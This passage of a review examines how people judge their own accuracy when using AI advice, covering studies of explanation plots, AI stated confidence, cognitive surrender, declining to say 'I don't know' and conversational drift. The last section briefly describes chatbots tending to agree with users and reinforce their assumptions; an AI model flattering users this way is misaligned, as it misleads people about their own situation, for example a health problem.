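If resolution varies from person to person, some people should gain more from AI than others. *Know Thyself* (Taudien, Walzner and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 people who received AI advice on a task rather than delegating it to the AI, and found that those who were better at the task needed higher metacognitive efficiency to gain from the advice. This is plausibly because a weak performer can improve just by following a good AI, whereas someone about as accurate as the AI gains only by telling which of the two is right. The study was exploratory, and 51 people is a small sample to divide by both skill and metacognitive efficiency.

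Other studies have found that people who use AI judge their own performance poorly, but the AI may not be the cause. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who declined the AI's advice were more confident in themselves when they had done better, while confidence and accuracy were unrelated among those who relied on it. Relying on advice may weaken self-knowledge, or people with less self-knowledge may be more inclined to rely on advice. Participants chose whether to rely on the advice, so either explanation could account for the result. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people using a chatbot overestimated how well they had done.

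One person's resolution is also harder to measure than a group's. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3, but much of that spread is probably noise because each person answered only six questions. The researchers also had to leave out everyone who got all the questions right or all of them wrong, since resolution measures how well a person separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

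Task difficulty also complicates comparisons between studies. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) found that people given AI guidance scored 0.13 on meta-d′, a measure of resolution where zero means none. The headache study's figures imply a score of about 1.1 for the physicians. But meta-d′ tends to be lower when people are less accurate, so the gap does not show that the physicians were better at judging their own accuracy. Rahnev (2025) argues that a good measure of metacognition should not depend on task performance, and found that existing measures also vary in precision.

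Claims that the least competent people are the most overconfident need similar care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, discusses a study of 40 first-year surgical residents in which the lowest-rated quarter overestimated their performance and the highest-rated quarter underestimated it. The study used the same external ratings to group the residents and to judge their self-assessments. A resident whom the assessors happened to rate too harshly could land in the bottom group and look overconfident, even if she had judged her own ability accurately.

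Better self-knowledge may not be enough, either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people across two experiments judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They stated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Each person worked with seven advisers in turn. One matched the participant's own accuracy and confidence, while others were more accurate, were less accurate, or had confidence unrelated to whether they were right.

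Zonca and colleagues calculated the best possible final answer on every trial from the information the participant had. Participants relied more on better advisers but still fell well short of the best possible accuracy, especially with those advisers. They gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight. How far they fell short depended on their calibration and resolution.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate and well calibrated they and the adviser were, but participants still made the same mistakes. They had the kind of information that Fügener and colleagues' participants seemed to lack, yet they did not apply it consistently from one trial to the next.

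## How explanations and stated confidence affect self-assessment

Zonca and colleagues' participants made poor use of direct information about their own accuracy. An explanation of how an AI reaches its predictions is less direct, but it lets people compare their own reasoning with the AI's. Suppose a loan officer learns that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She may start to doubt her own judgments of new clients. The example comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, in which von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test whether people use explanations of an AI to monitor themselves in this way.

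### Estate agents and an AI's pricing rules

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four city apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real listing price, and the ten best scorers won €50 each. Before pricing anything, the agents decided for each apartment whether to delegate the estimate to an AI. They did not know how accurate the AI was, and they learned their results only at the end.

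The researchers showed a randomly chosen group of agents one plot for each feature. The horizontal axis gives the value of the feature, and the vertical axis gives how far that value raises or lowers the AI's price estimate while the other features stay the same. The line for living space goes up because the AI estimates higher prices for larger apartments. The plot for year of construction is U-shaped because very old and very new buildings raise the estimate, while buildings from the 1960s lower it. An agent who assumed that older always means cheaper could see that the AI had learned a different pattern.

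The plots were made with SHAP, a popular method that splits each prediction into contributions from individual features. They showed the AI's general rules but not its estimate for any apartment the agents had to price.

| | Without plots | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Estimates they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overestimation | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
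| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, delegated or not | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.22), so von Zahn and colleagues attribute the better calibration to lower confidence. But that difference, which may be due to chance, accounts for about a quarter of the 14-point improvement. The agents' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not change significantly, so they did not simply conclude from the plots that apartments are hard for anyone to price.

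The agents who saw the plots were still very overconfident. If they had delegated every apartment, the average error would have been €113,524.

### Better self-knowledge or just less confidence?

People who expect to be right 54% of the time but are right 11% of the time will look better calibrated after anything that lowers their confidence. A stern warning might have had the same effect. The improvement in calibration therefore does not show that the plots helped agents tell which of their estimates to doubt.

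On the apartments that agents did not delegate to the AI, their average error was €477,712 without the plots and €289,856 with them, which suggests that agents with plots kept the ones they could price better. Delegating more apartments of any kind would also have reduced the overall error, because the AI was much more accurate than the agents. But if agents without plots had delegated 54% of apartments and the average errors had stayed the same, the overall error would have fallen only to about €290,000, which is roughly 30% of the improvement.

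The researchers also tested whether the plots had taught agents to price apartments better. They had each agent make one of the four delegation decisions before seeing anything about the apartment. An agent cannot pick out a difficult apartment without information, so a lower error on the ones she kept would have to come from better pricing. The plots made almost no difference to that error (€718, p = 0.99).

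This test is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 77 apartments, and the contrast with agents' decisions after seeing the features was significant only at the 10% level. Measuring errors in euros also gives expensive apartments a lot of weight, and the extra delegation was mostly in Munich and Berlin. A few expensive apartments in Munich could account for much of the gain.

The second experiment recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and the researchers analysed the results of the 152 who paid attention. For each of 30 loans from a peer-to-peer lending website, participants predicted whether the borrower had repaid it, rated their confidence and decided whether to delegate the prediction to the AI. The plots reduced overestimation from 11.8 to 4.2 points and raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%. The share of correct predictions, including the AI's on delegated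 loans, rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

Von Zahn and colleagues had already tested the loans on other people. They called a loan easier if at least 70% of that group had predicted it correctly, and harder otherwise.

| | Accuracy of the earlier group | Confidence without plots | Confidence with plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

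With the plots, confidence fell by 6.5 points on the harder loans and 3.6 on the easier ones, a significant difference (p < 0.01). If the plots had only made people less sure of themselves in general, it would have fallen equally on both. This is the best evidence in either experiment that explanations improve resolution.

The improvement is small, though. Without the plots, people were 2.3 points more confident about the easier loans than the harder ones. With the plots, they were 5.2 points more confident, while accuracy differed by 34 points. People were already underconfident about the easier loans, and the plots made that worse. The measure is also indirect, because it shows whether people sensed which loans others found difficult, and a participant may get right a loan that most people get wrong.

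For five of the loans, participants rated their confidence before seeing any details. With the plots, these ratings were lower by about the same amount for easier and harder loans, as expected when people can't tell them apart. So the plots seem to have lowered confidence in general, and lowered it further on harder loans when people could see the details. Only the further drop counts as better self-knowledge. This further drop affected what people did, since the plots significantly increased delegation and accuracy for the harder loans but not for the easier ones.

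### Explanations that contradict a person's reasoning

Participants in the second experiment also rated, from 1 to 7, how similar the AI's way of predicting was to their own. Among those who saw the plots and answered 5 or less, confidence fell substantially, and more so on the harder loans. Confidence barely changed among those who answered 6 or 7.

The physicians studied by Abdel-Karim and colleagues also reflected more after a disagreement, but they disagreed with the machine's answer to a particular case, whereas the loan experts disagreed with the AI's general rules. Von Zahn and colleagues compare the effect to Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it. A plot that contradicts an expert's assumptions may make her spell them out and notice the gaps.

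But nobody randomly assigned people to agree or disagree with the AI. A self-assured person may be more inclined both to say that the AI thinks as she does and to stay confident whatever she sees. This could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

If the result holds, explanations will not correct overconfidence in someone who shares the AI's faulty logic, because that person will find the plots reassuring, or at least not worrying. The plots may also make an expert lose confidence in a sound judgment, because they describe what the AI has learned, which could be an accidental pattern in its data.

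Both experiments were about delegation, and it is unclear whether advice works the same way. In an earlier experiment by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, people received an explanation with every prediction and changed their understanding of the task only where the explanations confirmed what they already believed. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that people notice what they have overlooked more easily from an overview of the AI's rules than from a series of separate explanations, such as the reasons a radiologist might read beside each alert.

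### When an AI's stated confidence helps

Many AI systems can also state how confident they are in each answer. People tend to trust an answer more when the stated confidence is high, and Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that this may happen even when the AI is no more accurate. They argue that stated confidence is useful only if it has good resolution, meaning that it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

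Their argument draws on studies of people working in pairs. Bahrami and colleagues had two people judge which of two displays contained a pattern with higher contrast, and let them talk when they disagreed. Pairs with similar ability did better than either member alone, apparently because they told each other how sure they were. When one person was much better than the other, the pair did worse than the better person alone. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs gained more when their members' confidence differed more reliably between right and wrong answers.

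In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers work out how much this matters. Suppose a person is right with probability c on every case and knows it. She should follow the AI when its stated confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keep her own answer. If she does this perfectly, then

joint accuracy = c × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(c) − logit(a)] / d − d/2

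Here a is the AI's accuracy, and d is the difference, in standard deviations, between its average confidence when right and when wrong. The function logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers on which its confidence is too low for her to follow it, and Φ(r + d) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first part of the formula therefore covers the cases she decides herself, and the second covers those in which she follows the AI and it is right.

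For a person who is right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results, where a resolution of 0.5 is chance.

| AI accuracy | Resolution of the AI's confidence | Best joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.76 | 78% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 81% |

The AI in the third row makes 50% more mistakes than the one in the last row, but it is the better adviser because the person can tell when to ignore it. If she is only guessing, she should always follow the AI, and the more accurate one is then the better adviser.

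Developers can often fix poor calibration after training. If an AI's stated confidence is 99% but it is right 80% of the time, a formula can scale its figures down. But rescaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve resolution. Li and Steyvers say that improving resolution usually requires changing the model or its training.

They also tested the idea on 110 people, who watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Their first answers were right about 55% of the time.

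| AI accuracy | Resolution of the AI's confidence | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no better at the task than the participants, yet it helped them as much as any other AI and significantly more than the first three. People did not use the figures perfectly. Someone who followed the AI in the fourth row whenever it was right and otherwise kept her own answer would have scored about 84%, if her errors and the AI's were independent.

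These conditions were very favourable. A resolution of 0.99 is close to perfect, and participants could learn how informative the AI's confidence was because they saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials. Doctors rarely get such feedback. Lee and colleagues propose telling users directly how informative the AI's confidence is, perhaps on a scale drawn like a thermometer, or with a short demonstration of one AI whose confidence is informative and one whose confidence isn't. They present no data on whether either would work. They also leave open whether the AI should report this itself or a separate system should monitor it, since an AI may be biased about its own confidence.

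People can also put in less effort when an AI states high confidence, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information and to a lesser extent because they underrated the AI. Putting in less effort is sensible if the AI's confidence is well founded, but otherwise people put less effort into checking answers that nobody has any other reason to question.

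### Does people's confidence drift towards the AI's?

Comparing one's own confidence with the AI's only works if the two are independent. When people make decisions together, their confidence levels tend to converge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether the same happens with an AI.

In one study, 270 people judged whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. In the middle round, they stated their own answer and confidence on each case before they saw the AI's, so the AI could influence that confidence only through earlier cases. The AI was right on 80% of the cases, and its confidence also averaged 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

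Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle round and was still closer in the last round, without the AI, than at the start. These shifts were modest, at about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, and did not depend significantly on whether participants made the final decision or only watched the AI make it. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right weakened the effect. With this feedback, their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the last round than in the first.

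Of the 270 participants, 201 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence meant becoming more overconfident. In the first round, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this correlation was no longer significant in later rounds. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration also made less accurate final decisions.

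Li and colleagues tested only one level of AI confidence, which is the weak point of their study. Most participants started below 80%, so anything that raised their confidence, including practice, would look like a drift towards the AI. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who started above 80% came down. But people who give unusually high ratings in one round tend to give less extreme ones in the next, with or without an AI. A second group whose AI averaged 65% confidence would have largely settled the matter.

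Other studies are consistent with both explanations. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people who saw AI advice gained more confidence in themselves during the task than people who did not, and relying on the advice was associated with larger gains. That could happen without anyone copying the AI's confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined to give advice, which is one way to signal doubt. The study found no evidence that this changed people's confidence in their own first answers.

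The AI's confidence has a clearer effect on how confident people are in their final decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation, or having none, made no difference. Among Li and colleagues' participants with an AI adviser, confidence in final decisions was on average within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for first answers. Much of this is reasonable, since an answer that a confident AI supports is more likely to be right if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. Becoming surer of one's own unaided answers is harder to justify, because the AI's confidence contains no information about them.

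### The effort of reading explanations

An explanation can improve a person's judgment only if she makes the effort to read it, and a language model's explanation may run to several paragraphs. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a diagram makes the reading easier. Their system turns a model's reasoning into a graph of boxes containing shortened statements, with lines showing which statements support or contradict others. Users can open a branch to see more detail.

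The experiment had 204 participants and used two kinds of puzzle. In the verbal puzzles, participants worked out, for instance, when someone could have gone to the park, given a list of what that person did at other times. In the visual puzzles, they chose the picture that completed a pattern. Participants answered each of 15 questions, read the model's reasoning as either text or a graph with the same content, and could then change their answer. In five of the questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

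| Effect of graphs compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Following the model's wrong answer | 14.4 points less often | No significant difference |
| Rejecting the model's right answer | No significant difference | 18.6 points more often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |
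| Reported mental load | Higher | Higher |

On the verbal puzzles, graphs reduced overreliance, but only on hard questions. A wrong step is probably easier to spot in a graph because it has its own box. One participant complained that "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", but that difficulty is a good reason to distrust the answer. The benefit seemed to go mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Graphs made these people less likely to follow wrong answers but, across both kinds of puzzle, also more likely to reject right ones.

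On the visual puzzles, participants found the graphs more engaging and more helpful, but did worse with them. They spent less time on each question, 28 seconds compared with 37. Wang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the feeling of understanding the graph gave them instead of checking. They cite the same finding by Rozenblit and Keil that von Zahn and colleagues use to explain why plots made experts less sure of themselves.

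That account doesn't fit the results very well. People who felt they understood the model's reasoning should have accepted more of its answers, right and wrong, but the clearest change was that they rejected more of the right ones. It seems more likely that the graphs were little help in solving the puzzle. Where a box described a shape in words, participants still had to match it to the picture, and they asked for highlighting on the picture itself.

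The experiment found that people are poor judges of which explanation format helps them. A company that chose between text and graphs by asking its users would pick the worse format for both kinds of puzzle. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether reading one was worth the effort.

An advantage of the estate agents' plots was that people read them only once, before they started work. Reading a separate explanation for each case takes time, even in the many cases where the AI is right and the person already agrees with it.

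## What conversational AI adds to the task

A diagnostic system returns a label or a rating, which a person can accept or reject. A chatbot such as ChatGPT leaves more of the work to its users, who have to decide what they want to know, put it into words, judge an answer that may run to several paragraphs, and then ask again or stop. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023) compare the user to a team manager, who has to know her goals, break them into tasks she can explain to others, assess the results and change the plan if they are poor. They argue that this work requires a great deal of monitoring and control.

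### A health question, step by step

Suppose a man has had a burning pain in his chest after meals for two weeks and wants to know whether he should see a doctor. In his case, the steps that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe look like this:

| Step | Monitoring | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Does he know what he wants to find out? | Splitting the problem into questions |
| Judging the answer | Could he spot a mistake in it? | Accepting it, reading on or checking another source |
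| Asking again | Was a poor answer due to his wording, the chatbot or chance? | Rewording, adding details or starting over |
| Deciding whether to use the chatbot | Would he do better without it? | Carrying on, or calling a doctor |

In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) observed 15 people going through these steps. The participants were aged 21 to 78, and four had never used a chatbot. Each thought aloud while asking a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o about two fictional health problems, which the researchers had written with a physician.

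Phrasing the question is already difficult. If the man types "What helps against heartburn?", he has diagnosed himself, and the answer will probably be about heartburn. A doctor would have asked him where it hurts and when. Nine of the 15 participants had trouble knowing how to begin or what to include, and 11 found it hard to describe bodily sensations in words the chatbot would interpret as intended. Six typed every symptom they could think of into one long message, while five added them one at a time. Ramesh and colleagues suggest describing symptoms together, because the combination can change the likely cause, but asking separately about causes, treatments and when to see a doctor.

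To judge the answer, the man needs to know how good he is at spotting medical mistakes. Seven participants received more information than they had asked for, and eight were unsure how to interpret long blocks of text that did not show which points mattered most. Five read mainly the headings and highlighted phrases, and four skipped to the closing summary. Six checked whether the first lines restated their question correctly, and trusted the rest more if they did. This is a reasonable way to test whether the chatbot has processed the question, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Five compared the answer with a familiar source such as the Mayo Clinic's website, which is a better test. Three asked for references, but these were sometimes research papers they could not understand.

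If the answer is unhelpful, the man has to work out why. He may have worded the question badly, the chatbot may be poor at this kind of question, or he may have been unlucky, since the same question can produce different answers. Each cause calls for a different response. Five participants got stuck rewording the same question. Six realised midway that they had left something out, but most found that adding it rarely changed the chatbot's explanation. Four people started again. This could matter a lot if the man remembers only at the end that climbing stairs also brings on the pain, which can point to a heart problem.

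Finally, the decision-maker has to decide whether to use the chatbot at all and when to stop. A diagnostic system finishes when it returns its label, but a chatbot can always offer another topic. Eight participants let its follow-up questions steer the conversation. One had meant to ask about treatment but said that when the chatbot brought up lifestyle, "I just followed that instead."

Tankelevitch and colleagues found similar problems in studies of programmers who used AI coding tools. Some students kept editing a poor suggestion for a long time before abandoning it, and some experienced users switched the tool off because it disrupted their work. But one of the studies they cite found no overreliance among novices learning to program with AI.

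Ramesh and colleagues' counts show that these difficulties occur, but 15 people with imaginary symptoms cannot show how common they are. The researchers also did not measure whether participants reached the right conclusions. Still, thinking aloud revealed problems that a questionnaire had missed, in which participants rated their metacognitive awareness at 16 out of 19 on average.

### Why fluent text is a poor cue

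People tend to take fluency as a sign that an answer is correct. This can work quite well with other people, because someone who knows a subject can usually explain it smoothly, while someone who is guessing tends to hesitate or hedge. A language model can write equally smooth prose whether or not its answer is correct, so readers lose a signal they are used to relying on.

Fluency can also mislead people about themselves. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues in which people expected to remember best the facts that came to mind most easily, but later remembered those facts less well. In another, by Stone and Storm, people whose online searches returned results faster were more confident that they would remember the information. Tankelevitch and colleagues infer that quick, effortless text may raise users' confidence both in the answer and in their own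 ability to evaluate it, and that they would then put less effort into checking it. This was an extrapolation, because at the time they knew of no studies that had measured and manipulated users' confidence in themselves with generative AI.

Other features of generated text make checking harder still. A long answer takes more effort to check, and people tend to lower their standards as the effort increases. Chatbots can also make subtle mistakes that a person would not make, so experience with colleagues' errors is less useful for spotting them. Some tasks, such as writing an email, have no correct answer to compare the result with.

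A chatbot's confident tone does not persuade everyone. One participant in Ramesh and colleagues' study said of the chatbot, "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right." The participant rightly discounted the tone but still had no better way to judge the answer.

### Confidence before and after advice

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* describes two experiments in which people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each task. In the first, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a dinner party and a team-building retreat. They could ask for advice that GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers had removed one important step from each piece. Participants could not write their own prompts, so the experiment isolates how they judged the advice.

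They asked for advice on 81% of the events, more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. When they asked, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to the advice on a measure of text similarity.

| | Asked for advice | Declined advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the steps in a model plan that people included | 55% | 27% |
| Plans that included the step missing from the advice | 15% | 30% |

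People who took advice wrote much fuller plans but were half as likely to include the missing step. They resemble the radiologist who overlooks what the AI has not flagged, since nothing in a polished plan shows that a step is missing. But people chose whether to ask for advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. GPT-4 also scored the plans, and it may have given higher scores to those that resembled its own advice.

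That choice also affects what the confidence ratings mean. In the first experiment, people who declined advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who asked for it. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and those who did gained confidence in both the AI and themselves. The second result is better evidence of the effect of advice, because the first compares people who wanted help with people who did not.

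The researchers also suggest that advice disrupts self-knowledge. In the first experiment, among people who asked for advice, those with more confidence in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. But they also copied less of the advice, which was very detailed. This may be a simpler explanation, because copying less would have made their plans shorter even if they judged their own abilities accurately.

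### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) adds AI, as a System 3 outside the brain, to the quick and slow reasoning that psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

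Three experiments with 1,372 people in total tested the idea. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a reasoning test in which an answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong, as in the well-known bat-and-ball puzzle. They could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

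| Correct answers | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback (212 people) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback (238 people) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants with access to the AI consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without the AI, and was not significantly lower for those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

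In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without the AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the AI at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those without pay and feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduce surrender. But pay and feedback helped people even more when they had no AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 points without pay and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less damage. People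 may have thought harder about every question, whether or not they had the AI.

Shaw and Nave count a response as surrender when someone consulted the AI and gave its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, this happened 73.2% of the time when people consulted the AI and it was wrong. This measure overstates the AI's influence, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. In the first experiment, people followed wrong advice on about 42% of the questions for which it was available (79.8% of the 52.8% on which they consulted the AI), but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 14.3 points. So the AI caused the wrong answer in roughly one third of these cases. In the rest, the person would probably have been wrong anyway, so those cases look more like false confirmation.

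The measure also cannot show how much people thought. Someone who read the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. The results would fit ordinary overreliance just as well, so they do not establish that explaining how people reason requires a third system.

The experiments also do not show what makes people surrender. Shaw and Nave point to the answers' fluent, confident tone, but they did not vary it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features cause surrender. Their paper is a preprint from January 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication yet.

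### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The man with chest pain may do best to conclude that he doesn't know what is wrong and should see a doctor. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether an AI makes people less willing to leave a question open, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people.

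The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on online text is likely to invent answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

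The first experiment, 1a, used the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments reused answers from 1a. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

| Experiment | People | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
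|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 812 in total | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 843 in total | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 853 in total | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

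People with the AI almost never answered "I don't know" (which includes blank and nonsensical answers), whether or not they had to ask for its advice. They answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out.

This was costly when money was at stake. By the figures for experiment 3, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Having money at stake made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were correct. They were also more willing to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect, but it was about the same with and without the AI.

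Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When people had neither the AI nor money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so they were close to perfectly calibrated. With the AI, average confidence was 75.9 and people got 10% right. People without the AI said "I don't know" less often in this experiment than in the others, possibly because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess.

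Newer models would have given better advice. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right about the others. The experiments therefore show what people do with wrong answers, but not how often they will receive them.

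### Is it reasonable to follow a source that is usually right?

Shaw and Nave grant that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Someone who has used ChatGPT has good reason to expect it to solve a short puzzle correctly, and the researchers had to give it hidden instructions to make it fail. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test may result from rational processes, so a wrong answer does not prove careless thinking.

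Shaw and Nave's figures support this reply more than one might expect. People with access to the AI answered 71.0% of questions correctly when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If half of the advice is right, as it roughly was in their first experiment, accuracy with the AI averages about 51%, so access still helps overall. By the same figures, it would help as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time.

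If the AI were right 95% of the time, people would still get only about 69% of the questions right, mainly because they consulted it on only about half of them. At that accuracy, they would lose much more by not asking the AI than by failing to check its answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues try to avoid this reply by using advice that was nearly always wrong, so that following it cannot count as sensible delegation. But participants did not know this. With money at stake, their average confidence with the AI was 73.5. If they meant that they had about a 74% chance of being right, they were correct to answer, because the payment rule rewards answering whenever that chance is above 50%. In Nelson and Narens' terms, they made sound control decisions based on faulty monitoring. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, but these figures fit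 the simpler explanation that people believed the AI. If it had been right three quarters of the time, saying "I don't know" less often would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

The reply has limits, though. Trusting a reliable source makes most sense when checking its answers takes a lot of effort, and people can check many reasoning puzzles, such as the bat-and-ball problem, in seconds. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment also received feedback that gave them a chance to notice the AI's frequent mistakes, but they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

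Reliability also depends on the subject. A chatbot that explains common illnesses very well may be poor at naming the colours of cartoon turtles, and users can't tell the difference from its tone. A user who trusts it because it is usually right is relying on an average taken mostly from other kinds of questions. A hospital can keep a record of the errors a radiologist's software makes because the software performs one task, but a chatbot's user would need a separate record for each kind of question.

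### Drift over long conversations

The experiments on confidence and surrender each lasted a single session. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that repeated exchanges with a chatbot can cause "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed change in what people ask and how sure they feel.

They argue that a user's existing beliefs influence how he words his questions. The chatbot then adapts its answer to that wording and to what it has stored about him, and it tends to agree with him. Because he trusts the answer and has left part of the thinking to the chatbot, his next question builds on that answer. Over time, he considers fewer possibilities and grows more confident without learning anything new. He may also check less and act sooner.

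If the man with chest pain begins by asking about heartburn, for example, he might go on to ask about antacids, diet and sleeping positions. After ten helpful answers, he may feel sure that he has heartburn, although he never asked what else could cause the pain. Each answer could be accurate, which is why Lopez-Lopez and colleagues say that more accurate chatbots would not solve the problem. Answers that seem to confirm a user's assumptions are also weak evidence for them, because those assumptions helped to produce the answers.

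Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present this as a set of conjectures and report no new experiment. They support it with earlier research on people's tendency to look for confirming information, chatbots' tendency to agree with users, and how people and AI systems influence each other's judgments over repeated interactions. They also cite press reports, including one about a man who spent weeks in a delusional conversation about a supposed mathematical breakthrough. Such cases show that conversations can go badly wrong, but not how often they do. People who are already becoming delusional may also be more likely to have these long conversations.

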